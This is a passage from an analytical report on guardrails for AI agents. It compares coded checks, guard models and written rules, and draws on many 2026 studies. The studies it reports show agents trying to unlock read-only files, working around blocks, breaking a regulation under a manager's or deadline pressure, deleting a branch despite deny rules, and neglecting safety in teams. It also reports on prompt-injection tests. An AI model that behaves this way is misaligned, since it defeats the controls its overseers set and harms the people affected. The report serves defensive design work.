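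These results also partly support the minimal side, because a single rule, which required the customer's confirmation, accounted for 61% of the blocks at the airline and 84% at the retailer. Each policy had at most 10 rules, so the experiment does not show how a set of 150 would behave.

### Enforcement in the operating system

A check on tool calls cannot monitor what a script does once it is running, so ActPlane puts its checks in the operating system, which handles every program the script starts. To enforce the rule "run tests before committing", it blocks `git commit`, the command that records a change to the code, unless the tests have passed since the last edit.

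Somebody has to specify which command runs the tests, and that differs between projects. Zheng and colleagues examined 1,361 rules in the instruction files of 64 popular projects:

| What the rule concerns | Share of rules |
|---|---|
| Reasoning, communication or style of output | 17% |
| The contents of files | 38% |
| A single action, such as running one command | 29% |
| Several actions, such as testing before committing | 16% |

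ActPlane can enforce the last two groups, which contain the 607 translated rules. Only 26% of the rules outside the first group specified every command and file that a check would need. The other 74% depended on knowledge of the project or the current task, so a central team could not write them once for everyone.

This is good evidence for local configuration, which ActPlane allows while keeping a fixed core. An agent that knows the project can add its own concrete rules but cannot weaken those that an administrator loaded before the agent started. The software firm could keep its six limits in the core and let each team's agent add the rest.

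All 607 translated rules were valid code, though not necessarily correct. Zheng and colleagues tested 38 of them on 190 scenarios in which an agent broke a rule or came close to breaking it. They counted a violation as handled correctly only if the agent then complied.

| Method | Violations handled correctly | Compliant work handled correctly | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| ActPlane | 86 of 114 | 58 of 76 | 75.8% |
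| ActPlane without explanations | 27 of 114 | 75 of 76 | 53.7% |
| A model that checks each tool call | 44 of 114 | 48 of 76 | 48.4% |
| Pattern rules for tool calls | 38 of 114 | 48 of 76 | 45.3% |

ActPlane's advantage came mostly from violations hidden inside scripts and other programs. In the second row, ActPlane blocked the agent without explaining why. It detected nearly as many violations, but the agent went on to comply in only 31% of those cases, compared with 98% when ActPlane told it which rule it had broken and what to do instead.

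ActPlane also wrongly interfered with 18 of the 76 compliant scenarios, 17 of them because the rule was too broad. These scenarios were designed to resemble violations, so the rate in ordinary work should be lower. In a separate test on 361 office and personal tasks, ActPlane prevented 78 of 106 unsafe outcomes but intervened in 16% of the tasks that had been safe without it.

### When a model has to do the checking

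When a policy exists only as prose, with no code to enforce it, a firm can use a guard model, a classifier like the one in auto mode. *AgentPolicyForge* (Shang, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach with ten kinds of policy, such as spending limits, restricted hours and access only to one's own records. In every harmful case, the agent was allowed to use the tool but not for that amount, on that record or in those circumstances.

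| What applies the policy | Harmful requests that got through | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Over 98% | 0% |
| The agent, after reading the policy | 13–15% | 9% |
| Three guard models without special training | 10–17% | 5–19% |
| A guard model trained on similar cases | 8% | 6–7% |

The first figure is high by design, because Shang and colleagues built the harmful cases from actions that broke the policy, taken by an agent that hadn't been given it, so the other rows are more useful to compare. An untrained guard did about as well as the agent did after reading the policy, and some other guards did worse, missing up to 33%. Training a guard helped, but the policies were synthetic and the test cases used the same ten kinds of policy as the training.

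A firm could use both, but the experiment did not test the combination. If 14% of harmful requests get past the agent and a guard misses 10% of those, 1.4% get through. The real figure would probably be higher, because two models are likely to make mistakes on the same cases. Shang and colleagues point out that when a rule can be written fully as code and the necessary data is available beforehand, the firm can use the code directly, without a guard.

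Guards and gates both react to a proposed action, so they cannot do much about a step that the agent never attempts. Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026), in *POLICYGUIDE*, turned each policy into a flowchart and had a second model track the agent's position in it. Before the agent replies to a customer, this model gives it the next required step. They measured the share of tasks that the agent completed correctly in all four attempts:

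| Simulated service | Without guidance | With guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Telecom | 0.19 | 0.61 |
| Airline | 0.46 | 0.62 |
| Retail | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Average | 0.42 | 0.62 |

Most of the average gain comes from telecom, where 54% of the policy's requirements concern the order of steps, compared with under 5% at the airline and the retailer. A flowchart therefore seems worth building for long procedures such as fault diagnosis, but would add little to a policy that mostly lists conditions.

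The system guides agents more than it enforces rules. It blocks an unauthorised change only once, so an agent that ignores the advice and immediately tries again can get through. It also costs about $0.40 a conversation, so its total cost grows noticeably with use, unlike that of coded rules.

### How many harmless actions would 150 rules block?

Suppose again that each rule wrongly blocks 0.1% of harmless actions, but independently, so that two rules sometimes block the same one. The chance that at least one of *n* rules blocks a given harmless action is

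1 − 0.999ⁿ

or 0.6% for six rules and 14% for 150. The longer set would do most of its damage at the level of whole tasks. If a task takes 15 actions, 89% of harmless tasks would run into at least one wrongful block.

The real figure is usually much lower because most rules concern few actions. In the system that Xiao, Sun and Chen (2026), in *AIR*, describe, each rule names the tool that triggers it, and the software ignores the rule whenever the agent uses a different tool. If only five of the 150 rules apply to a typical action, the long set blocks no more than the short one:

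| Rule set | Harmless actions blocked | 15-action tasks with at least one wrongful block |
|---|---|---|
| 6 rules, all apply | 0.6% | 9% |
| 150 rules, all apply | 14% | 89% |
| 150 rules, 5 apply to each action | 0.5% | 7% |

The rules' errors also overlap. An unusual but harmless command may trigger three rules at once, but it counts as one blocked action. If every wrongly blocked action triggered three of the 150 rules, the 14% would fall to 5%.

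Rules may differ in accuracy, and one careless rule can cause most of the wrongful blocks. Suppose 149 rules each wrongly block 0.01% of harmless actions and one careless rule blocks 5%. Together they block 6.4%. Deleting the careless rule reduces this to 1.5%, but removing 50 rules at random would probably leave that rule in place. The firm should therefore log which rule caused each block and start its review with the rules that block most.

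Guard models can have much higher error rates than 0.1%. When Shang and colleagues tested their trained guard on records of several agents working together, it wrongly blocked at least one action in 12 of 18 harmless runs. Runs averaged about 15 actions, so a false-block rate of 7% per action would produce roughly this result (1 − 0.93¹⁵ ≈ 66%).

Blocks can also prevent useful work while only slightly reducing the number of rules an agent breaks. Kang and colleagues tested an existing set of coded checks on the airline tasks. With these checks, the agent handled forbidden requests correctly in 97% of attempts, up from 87%, but completed permitted changes in only 21%, down from 43%. Yu and colleagues' gate raised overall success on the same airline benchmark, so the loss is not inevitable and depends on how well the rules fit the work and what the agent does after a block.

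### Keeping the rules correct

Two rules that work well separately can block each other. Suppose one rule forbids running tests until the agent has updated the test database, and another forbids updating the database until the tests have passed. The agent can do neither. Yu and colleagues' program looks for such deadlocks within a single rule but misses those between two rules. Six rules form 15 pairs, and 150 rules form 11,175. Software can search that many pairs, but somebody has to decide which rule takes priority.

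Someone also has to decide how to handle exceptions. In one of Yu and colleagues' airline conversations, a customer confirmed a booking, but the request failed because of a formatting error. When the agent tried again, the gate blocked it because the first attempt had used up the confirmation. The agent gave up and passed the customer to a human, although the customer had done nothing wrong.

Sharma's system is designed to interpret unclear rules strictly. If a file specifies `pnpm`, a tool for installing JavaScript packages, the system blocks three alternatives everywhere, even if the author meant the rule for only one folder. Developers can then reword the rule or mark an exception. This is safer than letting violations through, but with 150 loosely written rules, the firm could spend its first weeks working out what its policies were supposed to mean.

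Outdated rules also cause more trouble when software enforces them. An agent may ignore an outdated line in a rules file, but a coded check will keep blocking until somebody changes it. Sharma's checks flagged 5,435 possible violations in the existing code of the 12 projects. Reviewers examined 384 of them and judged about 17% to be false alarms. The rest may include code written before a rule existed and code that breaks rules the projects no longer follow, and only people who know the project can tell these apart.

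Sharma proposes testing rule changes the way developers test code changes, and regenerating only the checks whose text has changed. He also suggests that a blocked agent could propose a correction to a badly written rule. At the software firm, a person would have to approve the correction, because the third limit forbids agents from changing their own configuration.

Rules can also accumulate faster than people review them. AIR generates a new rule after each incident to prevent similar actions. This helps if the rule captures the real cause, but the rule set grows with every incident, as rules files already do. The firm should give each generated rule an owner and a review date.

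Testing a rule requires knowledge of both the software and the policy. An engineer can confirm that the rule reads the right data, but the person responsible for refunds is more likely to notice that it blocks a refund the company allows. Kang and colleagues likewise say that policy owners must review the flowcharts that a model produces. For each rule, the engineer and the policy owner could write four test cases, two with actions it should block and two with similar actions it should allow. At five minutes per case, six rules would need 24 cases and two hours of writing, while 150 rules would need 600 cases and 50 hours. Software can rerun all the cases whenever a rule, a tool or the model changes.

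### Where a large set is worth its cost

Yu and colleagues also tested their gate against prompt injection in four kinds of work, using only three or four rules in each. The central rule let the agent act only on targets the user had named, such as a particular payee or email address. In banking, it also allowed payees from the account's history.

| Type of work | Attacks that succeeded: no rules | With rules | Harmless tasks completed: no rules | With rules |
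|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel booking | 10.0% | 3.6% | 75.0% | 70.0% |
| Banking | 46.5% | 0% | 79.2% | 70.8% |
| Email, calendar and files | 7.3% | 0% | 87.5% | 65.0% |
| Team chat (Slack) | 70.5% | 0% | 90.5% | 14.3% |

The loss of useful work depends much more on how well a rule suits the work than on how many rules there are. It ranged from 5 to 76 points with almost the same number of rules, although the losses in travel and banking could be due to chance. A rule about named targets suits banking because the customer usually names the payee. In chat, a user may ask the agent to open a link that a colleague posted, and the rule cannot distinguish that link from an attacker's.

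A large set of enforced rules is therefore most promising in work such as banking, insurance, travel and customer service, where firms already have written procedures and the software records the facts the rules depend on. Suitable rules cover spending limits, identity checks, refund eligibility, approval by a second person and access to customer records. The evidence comes from simulations, so a firm should test each rule on its own records before enforcing it.

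Software enforcement is a poor choice for rules that depend on judgement, such as a rule that medical advice must be sound or that messages must be tactful. Gates like the one Yu and colleagues built check an agent's actions, not the text it writes. Long procedures such as fault diagnosis probably need guidance at each step, with hard blocks only on the few actions that could do serious damage.

The firm can judge each of its 150 rules by the same calculation. If a rule takes four hours to write and test and two hours a year to maintain, and wrongly blocks five actions a month, each wasting ten minutes of somebody's time, it will take up 16 hours in its first year. A limit on refunds could justify that time by stopping one mistaken $5,000 payment, but a rule about file names almost certainly could not.

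## Which findings about people carry over to agents?

Most of the older evidence on guardrails concerns doctors, administrators and developers. A finding about them carries over to AI agents only if its cause is also present where agents are used. Doctors click past drug alerts largely because most alerts turn out to be unimportant. Developers who answer an agent's permission prompts have the same experience, so the finding probably applies to them. It doesn't apply to a program that checks tool calls, because the program does not get used to false alarms.

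The cause behind a finding about people may be present in the person who supervises the agent, the organisation that configures it, or the agent itself. An agent can also behave like a tired person for a different reason, and then the usual remedy may not work. For example, agents break more rules when the list is long, but rest would not help them.

### Attention and effort

Limited attention clearly affects supervisors, since Anthropic's testers approved most dangerous commands and did worse as approval prompts accumulated. It also affects the security team, which reads logs and decides on exceptions. Agents have a partial equivalent, because they are more likely to miss a given rule in a long list, but a firm can start a new session or have the harness repeat the rule just before the relevant step. Both are much easier than restoring a person's attention. Alert fatigue is therefore a strong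 argument for fewer approval prompts but a weaker one for fewer rules.

The finding that people tolerate only limited effort carries over less well to agents. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) gave 12 coding agents 89 programming tasks with and without restrictions enforced by the operating system. The strictest setting allowed connections only to 205 listed internet domains, confined file writes to a small workspace and removed administrator rights. The agents were not told about the restrictions and discovered them only when an action failed.

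| Result on the 82 tasks that remained possible | No restrictions | Strictest setting |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeded | 72.5% | 65.1% |
| Ran out of time | 12.0% | 16.4% |
| Finished with a wrong solution | 12.8% | 15.5% |
| Stopped early | 2.4% | 2.7% |

People may lose patience when their work keeps failing, but these agents almost never gave up sooner. Instead, the organisation's average cost across all 89 tasks rose by 16% to 167%, depending on the agent, and every agent completed fewer tasks.

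This is a warning for the minimal side, because the strictest setting resembles the software firm's first two limits and substantially lowered success. Removing administrator rights alone lowered success to 66.9%, which accounts for most of the drop. The losses were concentrated in tasks whose standard solution no longer worked under the restrictions, where success fell from 70.3% to 54.5%. On the other tasks, it fell from 73.8% to 71.8%. The firm could therefore estimate the loss in advance by rerunning some finished jobs under its proposed limits. Davidovich and colleagues did not measure how much harm the restrictions would prevent.

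### Workarounds

People work around controls that get in the way of their jobs, and agents do too. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) started with 100 real coding sessions and used a model to simulate what happened next. In one scenario, the agent needed to edit a file but found it was read-only. Depending on the model, agents tried to remove the protection or get the same result another way in 87 to 94 of the 100 sessions.

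The agents often described the lock as a fault to repair, which is different from a person deciding that a rule is too much trouble. When Lim and Neo added a written rule against changing read-only files, two of the three models stopped trying completely. The third, Kimi K3, still tried in 13 of 100 sessions. Even a model that never tried in 100 sessions could have a true rate of about 3%, so a written rule alone would be a poor safeguard for a production database, though it is an easy way to prevent an honest misunderstanding.

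Explaining a block may also discourage workarounds, since explanations helped agents comply in the ActPlane tests. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) recommends stating who or what refused the action and that it did not happen, but does not establish how often models retry a refused action in a different form.

A workaround is harmless if it stays within the limits. In the tests by Davidovich and colleagues, agents often built a tool from source code because they could not download it, which cost money but broke no restriction. But if an agent can unlock a protected file, the protection has failed. The firm should therefore check that agents cannot lift any of its six limits, and spend less effort trying to block every other way to reach a legitimate result.

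### Configuration and diminishing returns

People's reluctance to configure security settings carries over to agent software almost unchanged, because people still choose the settings. Few public agent files declare permissions, and many developers' "allow" rules permit nearly anything. This reluctance doesn't apply to agents, which can turn hundreds of written rules into checks for a few cents each. That makes a comprehensive rule set cheaper to build, but people still have to decide what the rules should be and whether they work.

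Configuring a rule can also give false confidence that it works. *Losing and Reclaiming Control* (2026), a study of public incidents with coding agents, describes a case where Google's Gemini CLI showed 14 deny rules as active, yet the agent deleted a local branch twice. In three other episodes, the software blocked an action that the person had clearly authorised. A team that selects 50 rules from a library may have fewer than 50 in force and won't find out unless it tests them.

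How quickly returns diminish depends on how much the safeguards overlap. CIS's later safeguards added little coverage partly because earlier ones already covered the same techniques. A rule about refunds and a rule about software licences hardly overlap, so the CIS figures do not show that the second would add little. Two models that check the same action overlap a lot, especially if they tend to make the same mistakes.

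Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, measured this with small models that answered factual questions. If *N* forecasters have errors with an average correlation of *ρ*, they are worth

*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*)

independent forecasters. Copies of one model had a correlation of about 0.70, so ten were worth only 1.4. Going from 5 copies to 40 made almost no difference. Pairs of different models had a correlation of about 0.40, which would make ten worth 2.2.

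Suppose a firm uses two checks that each miss 10% of harmful actions. If their errors are independent, 1% of harmful actions get past both checks. That share rises to 4.6% if the errors have a correlation of 0.40, and to 7.3% if the correlation is 0.70. These correlations come from quiz questions, and the correlations for security checks could be quite different.

Using another company's model for the second check may help less than expected. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) reports that, in simulated financial markets, two highly capable models from different companies made more similar errors than two weaker models from the same company. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that a model that overlooks a type of security flaw when writing code is likely to overlook it when testing the code. After one model-based check, a sandbox or a coded rule will probably add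 more protection than another model.

| Mechanism | Person supervising | Organisation configuring | Agent | Evidence from agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited attention | Yes | Yes, when it reviews rules and exceptions | Partly, with long lists | Testers approved most dangerous commands, and models broke more rules in longer lists |
| Limited tolerance for effort | Yes | Yes, as money and staff time | Hardly at all | Restrictions raised costs, but early stops only from 2.4% to 2.7% |
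| Workarounds | Yes | Yes, if it grants careless exemptions | Yes, though often by mistake | Agents tried to get round a file lock in 87–94% of sessions without a written rule |
| Reluctance to configure | Yes | Yes | No | People write few or very broad permissions, while agents write checks cheaply |
| Diminishing returns from added controls | Only through extra prompts | Yes, where controls overlap | Yes, when models check models | Ten copies of a small model were worth about 1.4 independent ones |

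### Agents under social pressure

People are more likely to break a rule when a manager tells them to, and some agents are too. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) had 12 models play a company's purchasing assistant and choose a supplier of printer toner. An environmental regulation required the supplier to have a certificate for purchases over $1,000. The cheapest supplier with the certificate charged $5,200, while the cheapest without it charged $2,800.

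Some models' choices depended heavily on the regulation's wording and the stated penalty. The table shows how often four of these models chose a certified supplier.

| Model | Command, no fine mentioned | Command, small fine unlikely | Neutral statement, no fine mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 100% | 100% | 96% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 34% | 40% |
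| GLM 4.7 Flash | 83% | 62% | 19% |

Mentioning a small fine made Gemini 3 Flash much less likely to comply with a rule. Economists have seen the same effect in parents, who collected their children late more often after a daycare centre introduced a fine. The fine may turn a prohibition into a price, and in Gemini's case the expected fine was less than the cost of complying. A firm that wants its agent to obey a rule should state it as a command without mentioning a penalty.

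Okamoto and colleagues then added pressure from the organisation. When a manager had given blanket permission to choose any supplier, compliance fell to zero in 15 of the 48 combinations of model and fine level. A board policy of cutting costs reduced compliance even more consistently. Deadlines had the worst effect. When an employee said the purchase was urgent, no model complied more than 9% of the time with a small fine and no further instruction.

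Telling the assistant to follow the law whatever the user asked raised average compliance across nine kinds of pressure by 7 to 76 percentage points, depending on the model. Even with this instruction, only one model recovered to 100% compliance under urgency, while the other 11 complied between 0% and 45% of the time.

These results probably overstate how easily an agent drops a clear rule, because the tests of managers and deadlines described here used the neutral wording. Also, most of the models were open-weight, and each figure in the table comes from at most 25 attempts. Still, overall compliance before the added pressure ranged from 43.5% to 89.5% across models, and neither benchmark scores nor developers' descriptions of their training predicted how often a model complied.

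Social pressure affects a model through the text it reads, which is a reason to enforce rules more than a reason to keep the list short. A purchasing system that rejects uncertified suppliers will do so whatever the manager has written. Advisory rules are still useful if someone reviews the results, since the assistants mentioned the regulation in 96% of the violations.

### Who is responsible in a team of agents?

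People in groups often fail to act because each assumes somebody else will, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) found similar behaviour in teams of agents. In one task, a manager agent divided the work among eight programming agents building software to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

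The team had to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average. It could not do both, because treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Catching 27 of the 28 cases among the 100 test patients would therefore cost at least $1,445 per patient. The researchers compared the team's compromise with the choice a single agent made when it built the whole system.

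With Claude Mythos Preview, the team's software caught 59 percentage points fewer cases than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two. Agents in teams were less likely to test the complete system or to fix problems they found outside their own part.

| Arrangement | Extra sepsis cases caught, compared with the ordinary team | Extra cases after allowing for testing, discovery and attempted fixes |
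|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24 points | 4 points |
| Team with a group chat | 13 points | 3 points |
| Team with a safety lead | 26 points | 6 points |
| Team with a safety document | 15 points | 14 points |
| Team with both a lead and a document | 32 points | 12 points |

One of the eight programming agents was the safety lead, responsible for the whole system and allowed to change any file. Most of the benefit of having a safety lead disappears after controlling for whether an agent tested the system, found the harm and tried to fix it. This suggests that the role helped by getting an agent to do these things. The safety document, which the manager wrote before dividing up the work, seems to have helped by making the agents more cautious instead. The improvement with the group chat could be due to chance.

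Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, and neither did telling every agent that it was responsible for safety. A firm that adds "everyone is responsible for safety" to each agent's rules file may therefore gain little. Naming one responsible agent and giving it authority takes a single instruction, so this finding supports assigning responsibility clearly over adding more rules.

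The second task, recommending news articles, gives weaker support. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap there, at 3 points, and diffusion of responsibility explained the gap less well. All the models were Claude models. In another study, *Worse Together* (2026), agents acting for 4 to 16 researchers shared a limited computing budget. A team lead that ranked jobs by value helped all but the largest teams use the budget better.

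Teams can also lose the facts that a rule depends on. *Governance at the Boundary* (Li and Wang, 2026) tested agents on a bank's identity checks. No facts got lost in handovers when one agent did everything, but when a coordinator passed work to specialist agents, an older open-weight model left out 22 of 26 important facts, while a stronger model left out only 1 of 18. Some omissions hid a risk, which could cause a missed warning, and others hid evidence that cleared a customer, which could cause a false one. An enforced rule avoids this problem if it takes its facts from the bank's records rather than from an agent's summary.

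### Volume and persistence

A coding agent acts far more often than most people whose work a firm has to approve. At ten seconds each, reviewing the software firm's 500 daily actions would take 83 minutes, and ten agents working at that rate would need nearly 14 hours of review a day. With so many actions to review, the firm has reason to rely less on approval prompts and more on software enforcement, whether it has six rules or 150.

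Agents also keep trying after a refusal, which people seldom do. In the restricted runs by Davidovich and colleagues, an agent that hit the network block did so 10.5 times on average, and network blocks made up about 90% of all refusals. If the firm sends an alert for each refusal, one unavailable website could fill a reviewer's screen. The firm should group refusals by task and have the harness stop or ask a person after several refusals.

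Persistence is another reason to limit what an agent can access, because an agent that keeps trying may find a command that a list of bans omits.

### Identical copies

Copies of one model often make the same mistake, unlike employees, who make different ones. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) describes an experiment in which groups of 16 agents sent jobs to two simulated servers, one able to complete six jobs per round and the other two. In the version where every agent saw how many requests each server had just received, all 16 agents in each of the 12 groups chose the larger server first. The ten whose jobs failed all switched to the smaller one, and the eight still waiting then all switched back.

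Suppose each of 100 employees has a 1% chance of misreading a rule. If they err independently, there is a 63% chance that at least one will misread it, but hardly any chance that ten will. If 100 copies of an agent with the same 1% chance receive the same input and always respond alike, there is a 99% chance that none will misread it and a 1% chance that all of them will. The expected number of errors is one in both cases, but 100 simultaneous errors could shut down a company.

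Copying therefore strengthens the case for a mandatory core that limits the worst outcome. It also makes testing more valuable, because a correction that works for one copy should work for the others in the same situation. Varying the inputs can help too. When Ezaki and colleagues gave agents different numbers without explaining how to use the numbers, agents based on two of the models spread their requests more evenly and completed more jobs. A firm would not want its agents to interpret a safety rule differently, but it could stagger their work so that a mistake shows up before every copy has made it.

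### Abilities that change within months

A rule set for employees can stay in place for years because people's abilities change slowly. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report for the evaluation organisation METR that AI time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, which is about tenfold growth in a year. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The gain from one model to the next is hard to measure. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, describes a rise from about 5 to about 12 hours between two Claude models released two and a half months apart, but the 95% confidence interval for the second figure ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

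A firm that reviews its rules once a year will therefore be applying them to a very different agent by the end of that year. Some rules will have become unnecessary, as Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's tests suggested, and others may stop working because a more capable agent can find a way around them that its predecessor missed. The firm cannot assume that a newer model will need less supervision, since the most capable model had the largest gap between teams and single agents on one task and the smallest on the other.

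Rapid changes in models create the most work when a firm relies on a long list of advisory rules. To measure how often a new model breaks each of 150 written rules, the firm might run 100 trials per rule, or 15,000 in all, and then examine the failures. Coded checks give the same result for the same request, whichever model makes it. The firm would still need to test whether the new model can get round them, but it can do this thoroughly more easily for six limits than for 150.
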